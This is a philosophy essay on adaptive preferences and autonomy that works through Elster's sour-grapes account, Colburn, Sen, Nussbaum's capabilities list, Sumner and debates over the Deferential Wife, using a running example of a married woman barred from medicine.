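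In real cases, these processes can occur together. Mongin takes up Elster's example of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier may want only to be somewhere he has to fight, or he may also hope that fighting will make him brave. Ellen could likewise marry to close off an option for herself, then find years later that closing it had ended a wish she had meant to keep.

Elster's main test for telling adaptation from learning is whether the change in preference reverses when the options change back. Someone who has learned that she hates medicine will still hate it after the medical schools open to her. The fox, whose dislike of the grapes is an adaptation, will probably eat them if they fall to the ground. Nussbaum reports Elster's example of a person who prefers city life in the city and country life in the country.

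That example may not fit Elster's own definition. Mongin makes the point about a companion case, a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London and in London whenever he is in Paris. The man can take the boat at any time, so his options stay the same while his preference changes with his location. The same seems true of the person who likes the city when she is in it, unless she cannot leave.

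Habit raises a more serious difficulty, because it can be as irreversible as learning. Mongin describes a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the country out of nostalgia. He may know something about country life that other people don't, or he may be more like an addict. If the schools open when Ellen is forty and she feels no interest, she may have learned long ago that medicine was not for her, or she may have adapted so long ago that her new preference can no longer be reversed. Reversal is therefore good evidence of adaptation, but its absence is weak evidence against it. An observer can apply the test only by opening the medical schools, as Mill wanted to do.

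### Free to do otherwise

Elster gives another condition, which can be applied without waiting for the options to change. If a person wants to do x and is free to do it or not, then a lack of alternatives did not produce her want. She must also know that she is free, since the fox would have adapted to an imaginary fence too. A woman who knows she could practise medicine tomorrow and prefers to stay at home may be lazy or badly informed, or her father may have manipulated her, but she has not adapted her preference to a lack of alternatives.

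Ellen does not meet Elster's condition in any of her four histories. In the endorsement history, she would have chosen her marriage over medicine even if every option had been open to her, but she has no freedom to do otherwise. This does not show that her preference is adaptive. Freedom to do otherwise is enough to clear someone of the suspicion of adaptation, but a person who lacks it may still want what she wants for reasons of her own. In a society that closes most careers to women, Elster's condition will therefore clear very few of them, and it will fail to clear many whose preferences are not adaptive.

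Mongin finds two more criteria in the book. The first is that we can presume a person is autonomous if the best option she can conceive of is not available to her. If Ellen still ranks medicine first, her options evidently haven't determined her ranking. This is only a presumption, because some people want things precisely because they can't have them. Elster himself discusses such *counteradaptive* preferences under the proverb that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence. The second criterion, which Elster puts forward tentatively, is that a change in a person's options should not reverse a strict preference between x and y.

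### Was the Industrial Revolution a loss?

Elster used the Industrial Revolution to show what goes wrong when a utilitarian ignores how wants arise. He compares three situations: x is life before industry, y is the industrial society that people actually got, and z is a fairer industrial society that they did not get. Industry makes people aware of z, and once they take z into account, they think less of y. One way to fill in the example, with invented scores for how satisfying people find each situation, is this:

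| | x: before industry | y: industry as it was | z: fairer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged before | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Judged after | 2 | 3 | 9 |

A standard utilitarian would call the change bad because the villagers' satisfaction fell from 5 to 3. Yet none of them would go back, since they now rank y above x. Elster suggests that the change made them more autonomous. They had been content partly because they wanted nothing they could not have, and they became frustrated because they now wanted something better. Ellen's daughters may be less happy than she was for the same reason, and Elster would not take that as proof that somebody had harmed them.

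Mongin thinks that Elster's criteria conflict in this example, which is a problem because the example is pivotal. The new preferences are presumed autonomous because the villagers now rank z highest even though it is out of reach. But they used to rank x strictly above y and now rank y strictly above x, which violates the tentative criterion. Elster could reply that a reversal shows only that circumstances shaped at least one of the two rankings, and that here it was the earlier one. That reply would save the example but weaken the criterion, because an observer who saw only the reversal could not tell whether the villagers had lost an adaptive preference or acquired one.

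Mongin's other objection is harder to answer. To compare the two rankings, Elster needs villagers to have had views about y and z before either existed, which, as Mongin says, credits them with a premonition of the society to come. The utilitarian needs to know only how satisfied people were with their lives at each time, which is much easier to find out. The problem is less serious in Ellen's case, because she knows what doctors do and can say where she ranks their life, but it remains for a woman who has never heard of a profession and so cannot rank it.

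### Resignation that no ruler designed

On Elster's account, oppressed people can become resigned without their rulers intending it. The rulers may benefit from this resignation, but that benefit does not explain why it arose. Elster differs here from Mill and from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who treats the shaping of people's desires as a form of power over them.

The difference should not be exaggerated, since some of Mill's argument needs no plan either. But his young girl adapts because meekness is rewarded, whereas the fox gets nothing for despising grapes except relief from wanting them. Elster also had a general reason to doubt explanations by design. He thought it a fallacy to assume that everything that results from action can also be brought about on purpose. For example, nobody becomes spontaneous by trying. A husband who tried to make his wife sincerely willing might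 well fail for similar reasons, particularly if she noticed what he was doing.

If Elster is right, a critic of the marriage laws can question wives' contentment without first finding propaganda. Ellen may have resigned herself to not becoming a doctor even if her husband never said a word against women doctors. Removing propaganda might not be enough either, because the closed medical schools could go on producing resignation without it. However, the critic can no longer assume that someone meant to change Ellen's wishes. Whoever closed the schools is responsible for closing them, but he may not have intended the effect on her wishes or expected her to be happy.

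### What makes character planning better

Elster has to explain why a Stoic who trains herself to want only what she can have is any freer than the fox, since both can end with the same desires. La Fontaine, whose version of the fable heads Elster's chapter on sour grapes, even asks whether the fox did better to scorn the grapes than to complain. Elster answers that the Stoic acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. He also thinks that the results tend to differ. People who plan their desires usually raise their opinion of what they can get, whereas those who adapt as the fox does lower their opinion of what they can't get, and often come to dislike it more than the situation calls for.

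Mongin points out that this contrast is hard to express in ordinary utility theory because the theory has no absolute zero. If Ellen's ranking changes from D ≻ M to M ≻ D, the ranking doesn't show whether she came to value marriage more or medicine less.

Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, argues that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with preferences that cohere. Ellen might say that medicine is a dreary occupation while hoping that her sons will take it up and envying her brother his practice. Her view of medicine has changed but her related preferences have not, as one would expect if a drive had removed only the wish that hurt. If she had planned the change, she would have had to bring her other preferences into line. Such incoherence is a useful sign of adaptation, but coherence by itself can't guarantee autonomy, because a thorough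 enough upbringing could give a woman perfectly coherent preferences that are all suited to obedience.

Whether a change in someone's desires came from outside or from within does not settle whether it undermines her autonomy, though ordinary judgements of responsibility might suggest that it does. People usually excuse someone who acts on a desire that a hypnotist planted in her, but not someone who acts on a character she built herself. The fox, however, was changed by a drive of his own, and he had no more say in how it changed him than he would have had with a hypnotist.

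Many cases also fall between the fox and the Stoic. Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), mentions people who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up. They know roughly what they are doing, but they are not following a regimen. Breakey sees no reason why that much awareness should be too little for autonomy. If it is enough, many everyday adjustments that look like the fox's are partly autonomous. He thinks Elster's real target is the habit of disparaging the unattainable object and dwelling on its defects while still wanting it. This would explain both why foxes overshoot and why they change their minds so quickly when the grapes come within reach.

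### Colburn and covert influence

Elster says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but he doesn't fully explain why that should be bad for autonomy. Many harmless preferences also form unnoticed, such as a liking for the food one grew up with. Ben Colburn tries to fill this gap in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011). He takes autonomy to involve deciding for oneself what is worth pursuing, and argues that adaptation undermines it by *covert influence*. A preference is covertly influenced when the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it.

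The word "necessarily" matters here. A woman who likes porridge because her mother made it can learn this and still like it. But once the fox recognizes that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, he can't go on thinking so in the same way, since that explanation gives him no reason to believe they are sour. His preference depends on his not seeing where it came from. Nobody can decide on the basis of something that must stay hidden from them, so he can't have decided on this preference for himself. The Stoic can state the whole history of her preference and keep it. Colburn can therefore explain why character planning may support autonomy while adaptation damages it, without relying on whether planners upgrade and foxes downgrade.

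Colburn's account also groups some cases differently from Elster's. If Ellen's father made her despise doctors by a method that would stop working once she understood it, the influence was covert, and her preference is no more autonomous than if her own drive had produced it. Whether someone designed the influence then affects whom she can blame, but not whether the preference is hers.

The case is less clear if the adapted Ellen learns why her wish faded and doesn't mind. Christman would count her as autonomous. Colburn could say that the influence was never covert, or that it was covert but she has since found another basis for the preference. The second possibility seems quite common. People often begin by consoling themselves and later find that they like what they have.

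### The would-be bird, the short athlete and the woman who never wished

Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns far too much. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish, and are probably better off without it. She wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be the best basketball player, but most adjust to what they can achieve. They respond to their circumstances without deliberately shaping their characters, and they are not free to do otherwise. Their case therefore seems to have the same structure as the fox's, yet hardly anyone thinks that growing up this way is a misfortune.

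The bird example is weaker than it looks. Most adults no longer yearn to fly, but they might well accept wings if offered them. In that case they have lost the longing without changing their ranking, so they have no adaptive preference on the definition by option sets. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Nussbaum cites for the opposing view, thought that flying was worth desiring and that envying birds was rational.

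The basketball player is a harder case for Elster. Suppose she stops growing at five feet two and no longer wants to be a champion, even in imagination. If she has found out how dull the training is, her preference changed because she learned something. If she lost the wish only because she saw that she was too short, Elster has to call her preference non-autonomous. He could accept this and add that it does no harm, but then something besides a lack of autonomy must be wrong in Ellen's case.

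Colburn's theory handles the athlete better than Elster's. The athlete can say "I'm too short, so I took up chess" without threatening her love of chess. The influence would be covert only if she had persuaded herself that basketball was for oafs, as La Fontaine's fox calls the grapes fit only for louts. But Ellen's preference would also pass this test if she said calmly that she gave up on medicine because women can't practise it and that she no longer minds. Her preference may really be as autonomous as the athlete's. Unlike the athlete's height, Ellen's exclusion from medicine was other people's decision, and neither Elster's theory nor Colburn's addresses this difference.

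People who never wanted what they lack are harder for Elster's account to cover. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about it, because "they knew no other way". They might have preferred clean water had it been available, which satisfies one line of Elster's definition, and his phrase "adaptive preference formation" leaves room for preferences that were adaptive from the start. But if they had never wished for clean water, they had no frustrated wish, and so no dissonance for the drive he describes to relieve. Nussbaum therefore reads him as covering only people who first wanted something and then gave it up.

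Colburn's account separates these people by whether the influence on them is covert, meaning that it depends on their being unaware of it. A woman who accepts dirty water because she has never seen any other kind is not under covert influence. Someone could tell her why she accepts it, and she might or might not change her mind. The influence on Mill's girls is covert if their willingness to obey depends on believing that obedience is women's nature, because that belief would not easily survive the discovery that it came from their schooling. So Colburn can explain what is wrong with much of the training that Mill described, but not what is wrong with plain ignorance of anything better. A woman who wanted to be a doctor and lost the wish therefore counts as less autonomous than her sister who grew up without hearing that such a life existed, though the sister has had even less chance to decide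 what she wants. Amartya Sen's wider notion of adaptation, which includes lifelong habituation, covers both sisters.

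## Sen and Nussbaum on why satisfaction misleads

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, worried less than Elster about whether an adapted preference is a person's own, and more about what goes wrong when economists use satisfaction to measure how well people live. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. If a person's standard of living is just his happiness, this man is doing well, which Sen cannot believe. He accepts that happiness is part of what makes a life go well, but denies that it is all that matters.

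Economists have also equated a person's good with getting what she desires. Desiring something is closer to valuing it than being happy is, but Sen thinks that people's desires depend on their hopes. Someone who expects to be refused can spare herself disappointment by wanting little. Sen lists "the tamed housewife" with slaves, the unemployed and the destitute, who may get everything they want and still have little. He also points out that a person can consistently say that she still values something but has learned to be happy without it. Ellen might say this about medicine. Her contentment would then be sincere, but the visitor couldn't infer from it how much she valued a doctor's life.

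Sen worries about a systematic error in how people judge their lives. The people with the least reason to hope reduce their desires the most, so a survey will make the gap between the well off and the badly off look smaller than it is. Surveying more people will not correct this, because these errors do not cancel out as random errors tend to.

### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen's best-known example is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the figures usually quoted, 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, even though widows were typically worse off.

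Age may explain some of the difference. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that in the 1990s about 55 per cent of Indian women over sixty were widows, while about 15 per cent of men that age were widowers, partly because husbands were on average six years older than their wives. If the age gap was similar in 1944, the widowers in the survey may have been older than the widows and had more to complain about. But age alone probably doesn't explain why they were eighteen times as likely to complain.

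The premise that widows were worse off is also open to question. Jensen cites a finding that Indian widows are no more likely to live in poverty than non-widows. But researchers usually measure poverty by household, and a widow in a comfortable household may still be the last to eat and get the least medical care.

Even if the widows were much sicker than they said, the survey doesn't show why they said so little. Some may have adapted, others may have been afraid to complain about relatives who fed them, and others may have thought that aches and tiredness were part of being healthy. This last group would have been mistaken about their health, not satisfied despite knowing they were ill. The survey is good evidence that self-reports can mislead, but weaker evidence that adaptation was the reason. Researchers have since tested self-reported health in India on much larger samples.

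An invented example shows what such reports could do to policy. A clinic has one course of treatment left and two patients, whom it scores out of ten:

| | Satisfaction with health | Measured health | Satisfaction after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widower | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Widow | 8 | 3 | 9 |

A doctor who wants to help the less satisfied patient will treat the widower. A doctor who wants to produce the largest gain in satisfaction will also treat him, because treatment adds three points for him and one for the widow. The widow is much sicker, but she goes untreated under both rules because she complains so little.

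### When contentment affects who eats

Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that the deprived person's outlook also helps to keep her deprived. Some writers had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that a woman can be undernourished whether or not she thinks of herself as having separate interests. He adds that an outlook that attends only to the family helps sustain unequal shares of food and medicine, and that inequalities often survive "precisely by making allies out of the deprived".

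He explains this with a bargaining model. A husband and wife both gain by living together, but they have to divide what they produce. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, they settle on the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible. Each person's gain is measured from what he or she would have if they failed to agree. Sen suggests replacing their actual interests in this calculation with their interests as they perceive them.

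Suppose a couple has twelve bowls of rice, and each would have nothing without the other. If each cares only about his or her own bowls, the product is largest when both get six. Now suppose that the wife counts every bowl her husband eats as worth a quarter of a bowl to her. If he eats *h* bowls, she eats 12 − *h*, and her perceived gain is

(12 − *h*) + *h*/4 = 12 − 3*h*/4.

The product *h*(12 − 3*h*/4) is largest when *h* = 8, so he gets eight bowls and she gets four. Her perceived gain is 4 + 8/4 = 6, the same as when she had six bowls and cared only about herself. An economist who measured her perceived interest would conclude that nothing had changed, although she is eating a third less.

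The numbers are invented, and Sen claims only that the less a person's idea of her interests reflects her own well-being, the worse she tends to do. He also expects her to do worse if she would be left worse off when cooperation broke down, or if her family thinks she contributes less. Ellen is at a disadvantage on both counts, because she would lose her children if she left and nobody pays her for running the house.

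Someone could object that the wife's pleasure in her husband's meals is part of her good, so she has lost nothing. Sen answers by separating a person's *well-being* from her *agency*, by which he means her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals for other people. The wife may succeed as an agent when her husband eats well, but she is still hungry. This answer is convincing about food but less so about other things, because many people would say that their children's happiness makes their own lives go better.

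### Measuring what people can do

Sen also rejects judging how well people live by what they own. In his example of two poor men, the richer one buys and eats more food but is more undernourished, because he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. Food matters because of what it enables people to do and be. Sen therefore proposes looking at people's *functionings*, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame, and at their *capabilities*, their real opportunities to achieve these functionings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* defines a person's capability to live a good life by the set of valuable "beings and doings" to which she has real access.

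Survival is the most basic of these, and researchers can measure it without asking anyone how she feels. Sen compares the numbers of living women and men. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries as a whole. Among Indian states, the figure ranged from 87 in Haryana to 103 in Kerala. At Africa's ratio of 102, India would have had about 30 million more women alive. A satisfaction survey could not have revealed this loss, because the women who had died could not take part.

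Ellen does well on some capabilities in all four histories, since she has enough to eat and a good house. But she has no real opportunity to practise medicine, control her own earnings or leave with her children, whether or not she minds. Measuring capabilities therefore doesn't distinguish adaptation from endorsement, and neither did measuring satisfaction, but it does show that she lacks the same opportunities in both cases.

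Somebody still has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Sen never wanted to fix a complete list and preferred to leave much of the choice to public discussion. But the participants may have adapted too. If everyone in Ellen's town thinks a profession is of no value to a woman, they will leave it out. Clark warns in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach as well as for its rivals. As LibreTexts notes, the approach sometimes amounts to an account of well-being as the fulfilment of desires, and it then has the same problem it was supposed to solve.

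### Vasanti, Jayamma and the village without clean water

Nussbaum, who had worked with Sen, avoids this problem by specifying which capabilities matter. Three cases from her visits to India persuaded her that this was necessary. In one of them, Vasanti, who lived in Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with because they depended on their husbands and had left their own families to live with them. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and she and a friend now help other battered women to report their cases and press the police to act.

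Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men, although their work was heavier, and promoted only men to the skilled jobs. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma saw all this as simply how things were, and neither protested nor spent time wishing it were different.

Nussbaum argued against Elster using the example of women in Andhra Pradesh who did not know that they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. After a government programme reached them, they became much less content. They demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once that they were cleaner now.

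These are rather different problems. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information and changed their minds once they had it. Vasanti knew she was suffering, so she was resigned to the violence rather than content with it. Jayamma comes closest to the adapted Ellen, but a woman who sees no way to change her wages may have good reason not to put her energy into resenting them. Harriet Baber, who defends preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare, thinks that many such women are making the best of bad options, and Serene Khader has criticised Nussbaum for underestimating their agency. Still, anyone who took the women's lack of protest as evidence that their lives were acceptable would have been wrong in every case.

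### Counting every preference, or none

Nussbaum first considers two extreme ways for a government to treat such preferences. *Subjective welfarism* counts all existing preferences equally in social choice. This seems to respect people, because no official decides whose wishes are worth having. But it gives Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay the same standing as another woman's objection to it, and if enough women accept unequal pay, it gives a critic no grounds to object. It also counts the preferences of men who benefit from unequal pay.

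At the opposite extreme, *platonism* gives people's desires no weight in justifying claims about what is good. On this view, a philosopher can show by argument that something is good, whether or not anybody wants it. A platonist can condemn the kiln's wages, but he wouldn't have to reconsider his conclusions even if people kept rejecting them after long experience of living by them. Nussbaum finds this disrespectful, and thinks that people's desires often reflect some understanding of what is good for them.

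Most utilitarians instead count the preferences that people would have under better conditions, as Arneson does. Nussbaum objects that they can't say which conditions are better without relying on values that don't come from anyone's preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi counted only a person's *true preferences*, the ones she would have if she were fully informed and reasoned with care. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This exclusion is the easiest part of his view to criticize. A husband who enjoys humiliating his wife may know all the facts and reason flawlessly, but Harsanyi refuses to count his pleasure because he thinks members of a moral community owe one another goodwill. That is a good reason, but it is a moral principle that Harsanyi did not derive from the husband's preferences.

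The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way of testing desires that he described as value-free reflection. In *cognitive psychotherapy*, as he called it, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which of her desires survive. Nobody may influence her by praise, blame, reward, threat or personal authority. Nussbaum replies that excluding authority is itself a value judgement, because it assumes that a person should make up her own mind. Many traditions teach that a young woman forms her desires well when she defers to her parents, a priest or her husband. Someone raised in such a tradition could accept every fact Brandt offers and still deny that she should consider them by herself.

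Nussbaum agrees with both men about the values themselves, but she objects that they use these values without defending them, and so present a theory of what is good as though it were a theory of what people want. A utilitarian can partly answer this objection. Correcting false beliefs needs no moral principle, because people generally want the things they choose to be as they suppose them to be. This is enough to handle the case of clean water in Andhra Pradesh, but it does not justify excluding malice or explain why a priest's advice should count as interference rather than information.

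### Three arguments, and a reading of Mill

This criticism becomes the first of Nussbaum's three arguments for an independent account of what is good. She calls it the argument from appropriate procedure. She argues that any plausible theory has to reject preferences formed through ignorance, fear or intimidation, and that rejecting them already commits the theory to some values.

Nussbaum's argument from adaptation is that deprivation can shape preferences even when nobody is threatening or lying. But she, like Sen, counts lifelong habit as a form of adaptation, which creates a difficulty because everybody's preferences owe something to habit, including trivial ones such as a liking for porridge. To identify the habits that should worry a government, a critic needs to know which goods are, like health, so important that people should not have to get used to living without them.

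Nussbaum reads Mill as an early proponent of this view. She places him with Sen and against Elster, because most of the girls Mill describes never form an ambition that they could later abandon. On her reading, Mill can call the result a distortion because he already holds that liberty is a central human good. This would explain why he discounts women's willingness to obey but not their protests, a difference that Annas found hard to justify on utilitarian grounds. It also fits his high ranking of freedom among human wants. However, Mill supports that ranking by appealing to his readers' memories of growing up. He seems to have thought that people who had tried both dependence and freedom would prefer freedom, so his argument relies more on the desires of experienced people than Nussbaum wants hers to.

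The third argument, from intrinsic worth, is that some things matter whether or not people want them. If citizens lost interest in voting, a government would still wrong them by taking the vote away. Someone who thinks only satisfaction matters will not accept this, so the argument mainly appeals to people who already believe in rights. Ellen's neighbours would probably have accepted it for men's rights but rejected it for women's.

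### A list that leaves people free to decline

Nussbaum's own proposal is a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- living with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Each capability on Nussbaum's list has a threshold, a minimum level that a government should secure for every citizen. A high level of one capability doesn't make up for falling below the threshold in another, so a husband can't compensate his wife for violence by giving her a larger house. Nussbaum intends the list as a basis for constitutional principles, and she leaves open how much inequality a just society could allow above the threshold.

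Nussbaum accepts that many people will object to what is on her list of central capabilities. It contains, in her words, many items that "women over the ages have not wanted for themselves". A government that acts on the list will sometimes act against the wishes of the women it means to help, and this looks paternalistic.

Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should aim at capability without compelling anyone to function in a particular way. A person with plenty of food can choose to fast, and nobody need stop her, but a starving person who eats just as little has no such choice. For Vasanti, bodily integrity would mean having police who responded, a shelter to go to and some way of earning a living. She could have all of these and still go back to her husband. Since every woman would have the same protection, officials would not need to decide whether a particular wife's loyalty was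 adaptive before helping her, and would have no reason to override it afterwards.

This answers the crudest version of the charge, but two difficulties remain, one of which Nussbaum acknowledges. In her list, she values choice, by which she means critical reflection on how to live. Many people do not practise such reflection, and some do not admire it. A woman who thinks a good life consists in obedience is free to obey, but she will live under institutions whose designers did not share her ideal. The alternative may be no more neutral, since the people who designed the old marriage laws did not share Vasanti's later ideals either.

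The other difficulty is how to tell when someone has a capability. Suppose a village clinic treats everyone free, but a widow never goes because she was raised to believe that a widow's illness is not worth a doctor's time. If access to the clinic is enough to give her the capability, the government has done its duty even though she is still ill. If it isn't, the government has to change what she thinks of herself, which is closer to what critics of paternalism feared. The programme in Andhra Pradesh did something like this. Most people would not object to it, because it gave the women information they could check and encouraged them to make demands, but another programme could use the same justification for something closer to indoctrination.

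### What desires can confirm, and Jaggar's objection

Nussbaum still gives desire a supporting role in justifying the list, provided that people have adequate information and are free from fear and hierarchy. If women in such conditions come to want what is on the list, that is some evidence that it is right. It also suggests that a society based on the list would be stable, because people who have learned to read or to control their own money seldom want to go back. Vasanti's later life is an example. But Nussbaum thinks the main justification comes from argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she would not automatically change the list if it conflicted with informed desires.

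The philosopher Alison Jaggar attacked Nussbaum's method in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), though she does not dispute the value of health or bodily integrity. She objects that Nussbaum argues from judgements "we" are supposed to share, but selects those judgements herself and decides when they fit together. Jaggar thinks a professor at a rich American university should be particularly careful here, because poor women in India are in a weak position to correct her.

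Jaggar also doubts that informed desires give Nussbaum's list any independent support. Desires count as informed under conditions that include equality, education and freedom from intimidation, and these conditions come from the list or from the same values. Nussbaum can then treat women's agreement as evidence for her view and attribute their disagreement to adaptation or poor information. Mill faced the same charge of irrefutability, but it has more force against Nussbaum because he proposed to find out what women wanted by removing barriers, whereas she already has a list.

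The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh shows how far the objection applies. The programme's staff may have taught them to say that they were cleaner, and a visiting philosopher could easily mistake their repeating this for independent agreement. But whether dirty water was making them ill does not depend on what the staff taught them. So for capabilities like health, Nussbaum has evidence that her own values did not select, and she has much less for play or critical reflection on one's life. Jaggar would like philosophers to discuss the list on more equal terms with the people it concerns, so that these people can criticise the philosopher's assumptions as well as their own. That would be fairer, but the original problem would remain, because some of them may have adapted their preferences to their circumstances.

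### Sumner on satisfaction that counts

L. W. Sumner thinks Sen and Nussbaum reject satisfaction too quickly. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's welfare is her *authentic happiness*, meaning satisfaction with her life that is informed and autonomous. He agrees with Sen that oppressed people's reports can mislead, but he thinks this is because the reports may not express their own informed view of their lives. He sees no need to conclude that their welfare consists in something other than satisfaction.

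On Sumner's view, information matters if having it would change how satisfied the person is. He considers a woman who was happy for years with a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, Sumner leaves it to her to decide whether her happiness was worthless or whether she is glad to have had it. The women in Andhra Pradesh became dissatisfied when they learned about their water, so their earlier contentment fails his test, and Sumner can say so without consulting a list of capabilities.

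The autonomy requirement is meant to deal with people like Jayamma, who may know the facts and not mind them. If conditioning has lowered the standards by which a woman judges her life, her judgement is not fully her own. Sumner does not demand that an autonomous woman value independence or anything else in particular, so he needs a procedural theory of autonomy and faces the same problems as Elster and Christman. Nussbaum could also repeat her point about Brandt, that discounting satisfaction produced by conditioning relies on the value of independence. Sumner can answer that he relies on it only to find out what the woman herself thinks, since a theory that makes her the judge of her life has to identify which judgements are her own.

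Sumner treats people's reports as authoritative unless there is some reason to doubt that they are informed and autonomous. There is plenty of reason to doubt the 1944 widows' reports, so a government that followed him would not allocate medicine by them, and in practice it might well measure the widows' health directly, as Sen recommends. But doubting a woman's report does not entitle anyone else to answer for her. If the adapted Ellen's contentment is not autonomous, the visitor knows only that it doesn't settle how well her life is going, so her life might still be going well.

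Sumner and Nussbaum disagree most clearly about a woman who passes his tests, as Ellen does under endorsement. Sumner would say that her life is going well, even though she lacks several items on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum would say that the law still denies her something to which every citizen is entitled. Both can be right, because Sumner is describing Ellen's welfare and Nussbaum is describing what a government must provide. Ellen's happiness would then be no reason for Parliament to keep the medical schools closed to women, and opening them would not require her to enrol.

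## The case that accepting subordination can be reasonable and one's own

Ellen's husband asks her opinion and usually follows it, so she has opinions of her own even when she endorses her marriage. Philosophers who ask whether to take contented people at their word have mostly argued about a wife who has hardly any opinions of her own, the Deferential Wife of Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he can get a more attractive job in another city, she moves willingly and gives little weight to the friends she leaves behind. He doesn't defer to her about other things in exchange. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and those she does form matter less to her than his. She is happy, and "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

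Servility puzzled Hill because it seems to be a moral defect, like arrogance, yet nobody else seems entitled to complain if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests. He concluded that the Deferential Wife lacks self-respect, because she does not treat herself as a moral equal. Later philosophers have more often asked whether she governs her own life.

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett makes the case of the Deferential Wife harder by assuming that nobody threatens her, that a divorce would not ruin her, and that deference is not just the best of her bad options. Her husband may not have the power to coerce her. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, since most women who enter unequal relationships probably do so because their alternatives are worse. But a woman who serves her husband grudgingly, for security, has a problem with her options, much as a mugger's victim does,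 and Garnett wants to set that problem aside. If the Deferential Wife is still unfree, the cause must lie in her values or in how she came to have them. She is nearly the reverse of Ellen, who is not particularly deferential but whose husband has great power over her.

### How she passes Frankfurt's test

Harry Frankfurt holds that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, which depends on her desires about her own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't is divided against herself. The Deferential Wife wants to give the dinner party her husband has asked for, and she also wants to be moved by his wishes. Andrea Westlund, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the wife is remarkable partly because she seems so unambivalent about her role. Most people have more mixed feelings about their jobs, so on Frankfurt's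 test she is more clearly autonomous than they are.

Critics object that a hypnotist could implant both the desire to serve and the approval of that desire, and his victim would pass too. Christman's test is meant to avoid this by considering how she came to have the desire. But Paul Benson doubts that it helps when someone has absorbed a norm deeply enough. He describes a popular and successful student of eighteen who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had been aware of acquiring it. The Deferential Wife may be just as untroubled by how she came to have her values. As Garnett notes, she could have acquired them through the same kind of upbringing that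 gives other people theirs.

### Friedman, Westlund and Narayan on respecting her choice

Procedural theorists can accept that some subservient women are autonomous. Marilyn Friedman considers a wife who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. The wife may have come to prefer staying partly because she saw no alternative. Friedman still counts the preference as autonomous if the wife has reflected on it and it expresses what she "really cares about". It can be autonomous even if she knows that staying will leave her with less autonomy later, since autonomy is only one of the things people value.

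Friedman adds two qualifications. Reflection under coercive conditions is a less reliable guide to what someone cares about. And although the wife is autonomous enough to pass a threshold, she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This ranking seems hard to justify on a procedural theory. If the content of their conclusions doesn't matter, two women who have reflected equally well should be equally autonomous, even if they reach opposite conclusions about obedience. Friedman could say that the woman who rejects obedience will have more chances to reflect in future, but that concerns the rest of her life, not the choice she has just made.

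Diana Meyers offers procedural theorists a better way to account for a bad upbringing. She treats autonomy as a set of skills for finding out what one wants, deciding what sort of person to be and acting accordingly. A girl whose family values only marriage and motherhood may become good at everyday decisions without ever considering a career. She can then have considerable autonomy from day to day but much less over the course of her life. Meyers describes education programmes about female genital cutting that invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Because these programmes exercised the women's introspection and imagination, Meyers can say that they increased autonomy even if some of the women went on supporting the practice.

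Westlund is also a procedural theorist, but she thinks the Deferential Wife is almost certainly not autonomous. On her account, a self-governing person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. If a friend asked the Deferential Wife why she had given up her own friends for her husband's job, any answer she gave would rest on his reasons. Westlund contrasts her with a religious fundamentalist who accepts subordination but takes her critics seriously and replies to them, even though they don't persuade her. Westlund counts this woman as autonomous, but not one who accepts the same life and isn't prepared to respond to criticism. A visitor could apply this test to Ellen by disagreeing with her and seeing how she responded.

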